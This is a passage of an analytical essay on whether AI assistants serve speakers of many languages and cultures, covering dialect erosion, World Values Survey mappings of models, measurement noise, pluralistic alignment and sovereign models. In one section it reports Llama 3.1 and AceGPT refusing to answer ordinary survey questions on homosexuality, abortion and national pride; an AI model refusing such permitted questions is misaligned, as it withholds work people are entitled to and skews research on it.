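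Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The survey was also small. Cohere recruited 81 respondents through social media and research contacts, and the 89.5% represents about 60 of them. Half of all respondents worked in technology or engineering, where English is often the working language, and most respondents were fluent in English. The result shows that some people like this switch to English, but it can't show how common the habit is in Jakarta or Dakar. Some respondents may also be acting on experience with older models. Poor service most hurts people who have no English to switch to, and they were unlikely to fill in the survey.

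Switching could make the gap harder to close. If Hakka speakers write in Mandarin because the assistant is better at it, they produce less Hakka for the next model to learn from. Chang proposes this as a hypothesis to test, and adds that people also mix languages by choice, for reasons unrelated to technology. Switching is a harm of poor support only when people wouldn't do it if the assistant worked equally well in both languages.

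### Dialects and the standard variety

Dialects and registers are the least tested of the four levels, and better support for a language can even make some of them less well served. Chang argues that a large collection of text in a minority language may consist mainly of official documents, or of one dialect. For example, Sixian and Hailu are the largest of several Hakka dialects spoken in Taiwan. A developer that trained a model mostly on Sixian could report a higher score for "Hakka" even if the model rewrote a Hailu speaker's letter in Sixian. Chang offers this as a framework with propositions for others to test, and reports no measurements of any Hakka system.

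The risk is plausible because older technologies had similar effects. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, notes that the printing press helped standardize spelling and grammar around the dominant dialects. In her earlier experiment, machine-translation systems translated the English "president" as the masculine French *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. When the systems trained repeatedly on their own output, the plural *présidentes* disappeared. The small models in the study by Navneet and colleagues similarly eroded a register of Indian English by removing "kindly" and "respected sir".

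One of Cohere's respondents asked in the Kajkavian dialect of Croatian whether the number eleven tram was running, and couldn't get an answer. When the same person asked in English about a Toronto subway line, the answers were correct whichever nickname they used for it. Dialect and missing local information may both have contributed to the failure, and improving the score for standard Croatian wouldn't fix either problem.

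A standard is also useful, because schools need agreed spellings and a shared written form makes a language easier to teach and publish in. Chang accepts this and asks for "mainstreaming without homogenization", in which the assistant would keep other legitimate forms available and speakers would have real authority over corrections.

### Good service from the same few firms

Closing the language gap would not disperse power, because the companies that have done most to close it include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they succeed, a farmer in Odisha will have an excellent assistant in Odia but will still depend on the same few firms.

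Better access may even concentrate power further, because open-weight models are weakest where a local alternative would be most useful. *MGAL* (2026), a test with long texts, found that large open models matched closed ones in languages with plenty of text, but that closed models did clearly better in the others. Some of the open models that did worst in *DeepSEA* were small and old, so its comparison of open and closed models is unfair. But in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in English and fell behind it in the other languages. Someone who builds an Odia assistant on an open model may therefore start with a worse product than Google's existing one.

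A dominant assistant would also influence language itself. If one company's assistant became the usual way to write Hakka, the company's choice of training text would help determine which form of Hakka children learn to regard as correct.

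## Cultural values: what it means for an assistant to reflect a culture

An assistant can write flawless Arabic and still give advice that few people in Jordan would accept. Access to an assistant doesn't guarantee that its answers fit the user's culture. Researchers usually call this fit cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's knowledge, judgments and behaviour match those of a given population. A model can match a population in one of these ways but not the others.

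### Knowledge, skill and shared values

Suppose a man in Amman wants to turn down a place in his father's business and asks an assistant for help. The assistant has *knowledge* of his culture if it can explain what fathers there often expect of an eldest son. It has *skill* if it can apply that knowledge without being told to, for example by drafting a letter that lets the father save face. It *shares the values* of most people around him if, when the man asks what he ought to do, it gives his father's wishes as much weight as they would. An assistant could have the knowledge and skill without the values. For example, it could explain the custom correctly and write a tactful letter, but still advise him to follow his own ambitions because it is his life.

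*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between facts about a culture, its social norms and its values. It points out that values are the hardest to observe, because people in one community may apply the same value differently.

A model may know about a culture without applying that knowledge. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a request for sunscreen advice, which in some places also raises expectations about modest clothing. A model may know a lot about local dress but fail to connect it with sunscreen. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found that they picked a culture's documented behaviour from a list far more often than they produced it in their own words. When the prompt contained no cultural information, their free answers matched documented behaviour in five English-speaking countries, including Britain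 and the United States, 22 to 26 percentage points more often than elsewhere. Naming the country improved the free answers by 15 to 23 points, so the models had knowledge they didn't use until the country was named. Most cultural tests are multiple-choice and would miss this failure to use knowledge.

A model can also state a value without acting on it. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model might endorse deference to superiors in a questionnaire and then write a blunt email to the user's boss.

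*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can predict a population's values without expressing them as their own. It reports how four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of people's beliefs in about 120 countries and territories. GPT-5.4's answers differed from those of a country's people by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model that the user came from that country barely changed the gap, but asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer cut the gap to 0.27. GPT-5.4 could evidently predict some of what Jordanians think, but it did not express their opinions as its own when told that a Jordanian was asking. Gemini and Qwen also did best when predicting, while the wording made hardly any difference for Claude Sonnet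 4.6.

Asking the questions in the local language, without naming a country, did not bring GPT-5.4 any closer either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) likewise argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's ability to communicate in a language does not necessarily bring the values of its speakers.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Most claims that an assistant is "Western" rely on a chart that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and conformity, to self-expression values such as personal autonomy, tolerance and political participation. On the usual version of the chart, the Nordic countries are towards the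 upper right and many African and Middle Eastern countries are towards the lower left.

A country's position depends on how its people answer ten questions. They say how happy they are, whether they trust others, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives and how proud they are of their nationality. They also rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, choose the two most important of four national goals, and pick the qualities children should learn at home, such as independence or obedience.

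To draw the axes, researchers put all the answers on a common scale and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people. The top two combinations become the axes. Each respondent gets a score on both, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

A model can be put on the same map by asking it the ten questions and applying the same weights to its answers. Its distance from a country is then the ordinary straight-line distance,

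d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²),

where x and y are the positions on the two axes, *m* is the model and *c* is the country. A small distance means that the model's answers resemble the country's average answers. It says nothing about the tactful letter.

People also disagree about what the map means. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes movement towards the upper right as part of an "emancipatory moral progression". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) suggests reading the map as a set of relations between societies instead of a ranking. Someone who accepts the survey's view may see nothing wrong with an assistant in the upper right corner.

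*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024) was the first well-known attempt to place assistants on the cultural map. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. The researchers prompted each model in English to answer a survey as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they repeated the questions with nine variations on that phrase and averaged the results.

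All five models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, the most distant country. Every model leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer versions. The result is odd because the researchers had asked the models to answer as an average human being, whose values would not be very close to Finland's.

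When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it had been born and lived in Jordan, its cultural distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The equivalent prompt for Finland moved it further from Finland. GPT-4o could therefore give Jordanian answers, but did not do so by default. They could not tell whether the default came from the training text, the developers or the use of English. They also warned that answers to a questionnaire may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversation.

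### How far the readings can be trusted

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, August 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models and 88 countries. The models came from American, European and Chinese developers, plus AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic. The Western lean appeared again. Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in its self-expressive half. But their positions within that half varied widely. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about five units apart, further than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the earlier study.

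Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know how much of this variation was real. They asked each question ten times with the same wording, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. They also tried 30 wordings of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

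Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. The first measures variation between repeated runs, the second between wordings, and σ_culture between the average answers of different models. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the differences between models that the test is supposed to detect.

Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers vary by 0.4 between runs and 0.9 between wordings, while average answers vary by 1.0 between models. The ratio of noise to variation between models is (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1, so the reading cannot be trusted. Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately cautious. If they are independent, it is more usual to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a ratio of 0.98, just below the limit. Ratios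 only slightly above 1 are therefore borderline.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it, and reached 5.56 in the worst case. Large models can also be unreliable, since GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B, a small French model, by 2.4 units, which is more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. This was the largest shift, and one small Qwen model moved by only 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

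Two models could not be placed. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT refused the question about national pride. Countries disagree sharply about such subjects, so a model that avoids them leaves out the answers that would best reveal its position.

The Western lean is still detectable despite so much noise because σ_culture measures how much models differ from each other, not how much countries do. If all twelve models gave nearly the same liberal answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratios would be high, even though every model was far from Jordan. The critique therefore weakens the claim that one model is more Finnish than another much more than it weakens the claim that models in general lean towards self-expression. But all the prompts were again in English, so the lean could be weaker in other languages.

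A second critique is about the averages themselves. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and found that technical choices could reverse the conclusion. In two tests, he prompted Mistral's model to include its reasoning. When he sampled many answers, their average squared difference from American answers was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he always took the most probable next word instead, the difference was 0.188, larger than that between any two countries he compared (the maximum was 0.069, between Germany and Iran).

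Even the version of Mistral that matched Americans on average did not resemble a group of Americans. People's opinions on different questions are often related. For example, someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns across all pairs of questions and found that Mistral's differed more from the American pattern than any two countries' did from each other. Its answers were too consistent, as if everyone in the population held a stereotyped set of views.

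The questionnaire may also hide some of a model's cultural leanings. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that up to 30% of Llama's replies to direct questions were refusals, and 40% of Qwen's were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. The paper then replaced the questions with dilemmas, such as whether a company should exchange religious holidays for ones that staff choose. All three small models tested leaned further towards secular and self-expression values in the dilemmas than in the survey. People bring assistants dilemmas more often than ten-point scales, so the dilemmas are probably the better guide to the advice people get.

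### What newer models show

The leading models of 2026 estimate national opinion fairly accurately when they are told which country to consider. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the map's ten questions. The estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the countries' latest survey positions, measured on a smaller scale than the one Tao and colleagues used. They were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, and four of the five worst estimates were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

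When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries. The exact centre of the map is on average only 0.40 units from them, so the models were not simply describing a world average. However, the models were asked to make predictions about a population, so the results do not show what opinions they would offer as their own.

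*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of models' values with people's. It placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in a space with ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and self-direction. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Most of them were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the models responded to 625 scenarios written for the study while the people had answered a survey. Still, a map with only two axes can easily make a model's values look Finnish when Finland is just the nearest country and may be far away.

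*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models also lean Western by default. This matters for premise 6 because anyone who builds a local assistant on such a model starts from that default.

### Whether a national average is a culture

All of these studies treat a country as if it had one culture, and many others treat a language that way. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main stand-in for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Neither works well for Arabic or Spanish, which people speak in many countries with different values. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) points out that religion, age and class also distinguish cultures, as do combinations such as the Indian middle class.

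A country's average answer may also match no one's actual view. If half of a country rates abortion as 1 out of 10 and the other half as 9, an assistant that answered 5 would match the average but agree with no one. Inglehart and Welzel say their two axes explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. Tao and colleagues found that the same axes explain only 39% of the variation between individuals, so the map describes countries much better than the people in them. Zhang and colleagues sorted respondents around the world into five broad types, the largest made up of people who prize novelty and independence, and found that countries differed mainly in the proportions of each type.

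In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested how much everyday knowledge is shared across India. Their benchmark, Indica, divides the country into North, South, East, West and Central regions. They asked five people from each region the same 611 questions about things like food, festivals, school and traffic. A region reached consensus if at least four of its five people gave the same answer. On 515 questions, at least one region reached consensus, but all five did on only 132. All five regions gave the same answer on 52 of those 132 (39.4%).

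The steps before the study's headline figure of 39.4% are just as informative. On most questions, at least one region had no internal consensus, so treating India as five regional cultures instead of one would still leave a lot of disagreement within regions. The regions agreed most often about traffic and least often about festivals. For example, when asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named the bull-taming sport jallikattu and people in Central India named kite flying.

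The study probably overstates the differences somewhat. Five people recruited online can't represent a region of hundreds of millions, and the rules for agreement were strict. If participants from one region named silk as the auspicious fabric for celebrations and those from another named silk and cotton, the study counted the regions as disagreeing.

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question named the region, only 13% to 21% of the models' answers were fully correct, though most of the rest were partly right. When the question named no region, the models chose answers from North and Central India 30% to 40% more often than chance would predict. The most common gift for new parents is jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West, so a model that answers "jewellery" for India presents a northern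 custom as national. An assistant built for India as a whole could therefore misrepresent Tamil culture, much as a Californian assistant misrepresents Indian culture.

Opinions also keep changing after a model is trained. When the prompt gave no date, the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested described each country in a way that best matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In six countries, including India and Japan, values had moved in one direction and then reversed. The models correctly reproduced these reversals in only 4 of 24 attempts.

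### Majority prejudice

*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) quotes a definition of cultural alignment as making AI "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms" of a group. Researchers measure alignment with surveys that include questions such as whether men make better business executives than women do. If most people in a country say yes, a perfectly aligned assistant would also say that men make better executives, including to a woman asking whether she should apply for a promotion.

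There is some evidence that this problem occurs in practice. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models' answers to the World Values Survey with human rights principles (WEIRD stands for "Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic"). BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less Western, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce statements that violated those principles, especially on gender. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The difference is small, and its cause is unclear. BLOOM dates from 2022 and had far less preference training than GPT-4, so its answers may reflect less developed training rather than the values of any culture.

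Reflecting local attitudes can also be bad for the person asking, even when no prejudice is involved. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models judged a friend's depression as less serious in Chinese than in English, and were less likely to suggest a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference between people who read the information in the two languages. The models therefore reproduced a real cultural difference, but their answers could make a depressed friend less likely to get needed treatment.

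Defenders of cultural fit can answer that the objection applies only to shared values. Knowledge and skill are useful to everyone, and perhaps most useful to people in danger from the majority. A woman who plans to leave a violent husband is safer with an assistant that knows the local divorce law and can anticipate how her relatives will react, whether or not it agrees with them. This answer seems right, and knowledge and skill are a large part of what people want from a culturally suitable assistant, including the advice about land that the Wolof speaker needed.

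They can also deny that the majority's views define the culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) notes that a high score on its measure shows only that a model's answers match the most common pattern. A feminist in Amman is as Jordanian as her father, and an assistant with a good knowledge of Jordan would be able to describe Jordanians' disagreements as well as their most common views. But adapting to each user instead of the nation creates another problem, because the user may be the husband who wants to know where his wife is.

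Human rights could set a limit that no local value overrides. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* used charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa alongside the Universal Declaration, so such a limit need not be purely Western. It would rule out the clearest cases, such as advice that treats women as property, but it would not settle everything. Abortion and homosexuality are among the map's ten questions because countries disagree about them, and any rule that decided those questions for everyone would take a side.

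Some people would be glad of an assistant that doesn't reflect the culture around them. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) argues that in places where most people are hostile to women, gay people or disabled people, a more liberal model can offer them safety. For a gay teenager in a very conservative town, an assistant's Western lean may be its most valuable feature. But that safety depends on the company, and an owner can change an assistant's answers overnight, as Musk did with Grok. Several independent assistants in the same country, at least one of which gave answers supportive of gay people, would protect the teenager better than a single liberal one from abroad or a national one tuned to the country's average views.

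## Whether one firm's assistant can serve many cultures

A single assistant, unlike a newspaper, can adapt to each user. If it did this well enough for both the Wolof speaker in Senegal and the man in Amman, neither would need an assistant from another maker. This is probably the best argument against premise 5. Every improvement to the shared model would reach all its users at once, including groups such as Hakka speakers, who are too few to pay for a leading model of their own. People who disagree with most of their compatriots could also ask for a different perspective, which a national assistant might not allow.

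OpenAI argues in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a few countries can develop leading models, and that the others need to know how to adapt the best model available. OpenAI offers governments this kind of adaptation, so it has an interest in the argument.

### Three ways for one model to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment refers to efforts to make a model serve people who disagree with each other. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

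*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. When a question has no settled answer, the model presents every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This is a form of internal pluralism, and it may not need several models. An earlier system combined the answers of separate models for different communities, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present a range of views by itself. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and if they include too many, a fringe medical theory gets the same space as the standard one.

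*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can faithfully adopt a perspective someone specifies, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. This is the form of pluralism closest to cultural fit. But the developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. For example, a model told to answer as an Indian might describe a northern Indian custom to a Tamil user.

*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes this as

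P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and P_H is the share of people in group *g* who give that answer.

Suppose 55% of a population answers yes to a question and 45% answers no. A model that always answers yes matches the majority and misrepresents the other 45%. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer yes 55% of the time. But if researchers score each answer by whether it agrees with a randomly chosen person, the model that always answers yes scores 55%, while the more faithful model scores 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%. A developer who trains for that score will end up with a model that always answers yes.

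Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll. It is less useful to someone who wants advice, because they ask once and get one answer, effectively picked at random. Overton pluralism would serve them better, because the assistant could tell them that most people around them would say yes but nearly half would not.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the *Model Spec* (2025), state that localisation in products such as ChatGPT should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. In February 2026, OpenAI added that localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A pilot version for students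 in Estonia follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI also says that a locally relevant assistant should reflect cultural norms and values, but the rule about facts doesn't settle how far localisation may change its advice on moral questions.

Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company wants them to have. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed and to lean towards balanced information on political questions. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, acknowledges real ethical disagreement but sees "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures" (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). Her examples are that people like being respected and don't like being manipulated. These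 are plausible, but they concern how an assistant should treat people and don't settle whether a daughter should marry against her parents' wishes.

Google's *Our approach* says that its assistant, Gemini, should present several points of view on divisive topics unless the user asks for a specific one. In the terms above, Gemini should be Overton-pluralistic by default and steerable on request. None of the three companies promises that its assistant will answer Jordanians according to the values most Jordanians hold.

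### Adapting through the prompt

The cheapest way to adapt an assistant is to tell it where the user lives. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 by turning 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice. In one of them, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son has told him that he is gay. Each request opened with a sentence naming one of 12 countries, from Sweden to Bangladesh. The same model then rated, on the survey's own scale, which position each piece of advice supported. (A human coder checked 40 of the ratings and largely agreed.)

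Naming the country changed the rating in only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's actual views, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. Only 3.5% of the replies left the matter to the user's own culture or values, while 80% of replies about gender and family gave a clear recommendation. Pourdavood concludes that Claude adjusts its rhetoric but not its values, though even the mix of firm and cautious replies was much the same in every country.

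The ratings show which side Claude took, not whether it mentioned Egyptian law or how to handle the grandparents. Claude could have had the knowledge and skill discussed earlier without sharing local values. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries disagree most, and the model tested is older than Claude's current constitution.

Wedgwood and colleagues (July 2026) tested four models on 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. The table shows how much closer, on a scale from 0 to 1, each model's answers came to the country's survey results than its answers in English with no country named. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

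| Model | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Even the best result closed only about a fifth of the original gap. The models did best on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Prediction helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and very little for Britain, Canada and the United States, so the models seem to predict broad differences between countries better than subtle ones.

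The remaining gap makes the models look worse than they are, because each model gave a single answer to each question and the researchers compared it with the whole spread of people's answers. In the population that splits 55 to 45, even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.45.

A longer prompt helps a little more. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had three models write descriptions of a country's norms from a few survey results, then gave the models those descriptions. In the best case, the average match with 18 countries rose from 65.6 to 68.2 out of 100. When the descriptions also drew on less popular answers, the same model scored only 65.9. The researchers suggest that the extra information acted as noise, but they counted only the majority's answer as correct, so knowing the minority's views could hardly have helped.

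### Adjusting the model itself

A developer can also change a model's internal activity while it is producing an answer, which researchers call activation steering. Dang and colleagues, whose workplace and family dilemmas came up earlier, used it on the same three small open-weight models. They first ran a model on pairs of texts that described the same dilemma but ended in opposite choices. They recorded the model's internal state for each text, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The result, *v*, is a direction that runs from one value towards its opposite. To steer the model, they added some of it to the internal state *h*:

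h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, so a company could use a different setting for each user.

The targets were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering combined with a prompt describing the country brought the models closer to the target, on average, than either method did alone. But for each unit that steering alone moved a model along the intended axis of the cultural map, it also moved the model 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis. Making an assistant more religious, to suit a devout population that also values self-expression, would therefore tend to make it less tolerant. The two axes are also correlated across real countries, so the models may have learned the link from people. Steering also reduced general ability somewhat. In the worst case, Gemma's accuracy on an exam fell from 61% to 53%.

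Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, can help one group at the expense of another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate how important God is, from 1 to 10, as members of 63 groups defined by age, sex and education in China, Slovakia and the United States. Bielik, an open-weight Polish model, was least accurate for five American groups. The researchers fine-tuned it on those groups' answers to questions about other subjects, which took less than 14 minutes on one chip. Its error fell by 16.8% for those five groups but rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese groups, and the five groups it now represented worst were all made up of older Chinese people. The same method made a small Qwen model worse at representing even the Chinese groups it was meant to help.

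Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned cultural patterns that carry over from one subject to another. But it may simply have learned to pick higher numbers, which would suit religious Americans and Slovaks and misrepresent secular Chinese people. This kind of fine-tuning produces a small add-on that can be left off, so a company could limit the damage by using it only for the group it was meant for. The company would then have to know, or guess, which group each user belongs to.

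### Matching a country by flattening it

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a more general drawback. They fine-tuned six small open-weight models on survey answers from 14 countries and asked each to answer 31 questions as particular people, described by traits such as country, sex, age, class and education. Fine-tuning brought every model closer to the real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

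Fine-tuning also made the models' answers much more alike across countries. The study's diversity score measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, and is 0 if everyone answers identically. Real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and less than 11 after it. One version of Gemma fell to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander, even though its match with the survey had improved.

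The answers to each question also became less varied. Real people used an average of 3.6 of the available options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7. Most of the models chose the most popular answer more often than people do. This fits the example of the model that always says yes, since repeating one popular answer is an easy way to raise a matching score. It doesn't explain every case, though. Most people said they trusted foreigners "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

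For some people, even the matching score fell after fine-tuning. For one Nigerian profile, it fell in every family of models, from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen.

All the models were small, and Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested only one kind of fine-tuning, on multiple-choice answers, training each model on all 14 countries together. A separate add-on for each country might preserve the differences between countries, but it could still hide disagreements within them. A global company that tuned its assistant this way might please most people in Amman and give worse answers to the Jordanian feminist. Setting out the range of views avoids that problem because the model doesn't have to pick one answer for a whole country.

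### Whether adaptation reaches what a model knows

Abiri and Towfigh think that all such methods come too late. They argue that preference training, written principles and hidden instructions change a model's answers but not its underlying knowledge, so the majority's assumptions remain its baseline. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, including the choice of training text, because rules about a model's answers can't fix the problem.

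Some of the results above fit this thesis. Claude gave a father in Egypt much the same advice as one in Sweden, and fine-tuning made the answers match a survey better, partly by making them cruder.

But "what a model knows" covers both the information it has and the outlook its answers reflect by default. GPT-5.4 predicted national opinion using information that its default answers didn't use. Dang and colleagues changed models' choices without giving them any new text to learn from, which suggests that the models already contained alternatives to their default outlook. Fine-tuning can also greatly change how a model works internally. Zhang, Xu and Zhang looked at the internal units that were most active when a model answered the survey. In most cases, fewer than 10% of them were still among the most active after fine-tuning, though the answers became less varied.

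The case for diverse assistants is stronger where models lack information about a culture. No prompt can make a model recall a custom that nobody wrote down, and naming the region did not solve the problem for the models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested on Indian customs. Further training on a community's own texts, which is part of the plan for Project Tapestry, could fill some of these gaps.

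Abiri and Towfigh's examples of promising research also count against the strict version of their thesis. One project connects a base model to smaller models trained for particular communities. Two others produce cultural material for further training, and the last changes the alignment process to preserve the spread of people's values. None of the four builds a new base model, so if they work, much can be repaired after the first stage of training.

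### Who controls the settings

Even if the technical problems were solved and one company's assistant suited everyone, the company would still control the settings of every local version. It could withdraw the Senegalese version after a dispute with the government, or because too few people paid for it. Users would have an assistant that suited them, but power over it would be as concentrated as before.

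A government may also want a say in the settings. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* cites one unnamed person who worked on the project as saying that the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The chairman of G42, an AI company, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that OpenAI is fine-tuning an existing model to save money. The global ChatGPT will remain available in the country, with notices where local law restricts an answer. One person's account of the government's hopes doesn't show what OpenAI will agree to, and a chatbot that took the monarchy's side would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts. But the people who will use the chatbot have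 no obvious part in the negotiations between the company and the state.

Defenders of the single assistant can reply that published rules and competition limit what a company can do. Published rules let outsiders tell a deliberate policy from a fault and sometimes trace a slant to its source, as with Grok. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents its rules as part of an effort to keep control of AI from being "concentrated in the hands of a few". However, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that publishing the full rules means little without a commitment to keep publishing them, because a company could later make its real rules secret without breaking a promise. The October 2025 *Model Spec* does commit OpenAI to being open about significant changes to ChatGPT, including changes made because of local laws, but OpenAI can rewrite that commitment.

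Competition should give local settings some protection, because people notice when their assistant stops speaking Wolof. But they can only switch if another company's assistant speaks it. The reply therefore depends on having several independent makers, which is much of what premise 5 requires, but not on having a separate assistant for every culture. Three global companies that all served Wolof speakers well would give them access and fit, and some protection against any one of the three, but not against a government that could pressure all of them.

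## National and regional models: whether local training yields local values

Premise 6 is no longer only a hope, because several countries now have their own models. When an interviewer in Paris asked LeCun in June 2026 when joint training would happen, he said it already was and pointed to national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India, the French Tech Journal reports. These are usually called sovereign models, meaning that a country or community controls them and builds them for its own languages and laws. India has 12 under way with government support, according to its Press Information Bureau.

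A sovereign model can help disperse power even if its values are foreign, because no company in California can change its answers overnight. But it can do this only if people use it. It improves cultural fit only if it handles local customs and opinions better than foreign assistants do, which its makers usually promise.

### Building a base model or adapting one

A country can train its own base model from scratch. In Switzerland, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre did this with Apertus. They chose all 15 trillion tokens of its training text. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that about 40% of this text is not in English and that the text covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh. The project drew on a grant of over 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one specialised chip),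 according to EPFL's *Apertus*, though other models shared that grant. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, the whole grant would be worth $20 million, far less than the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs.

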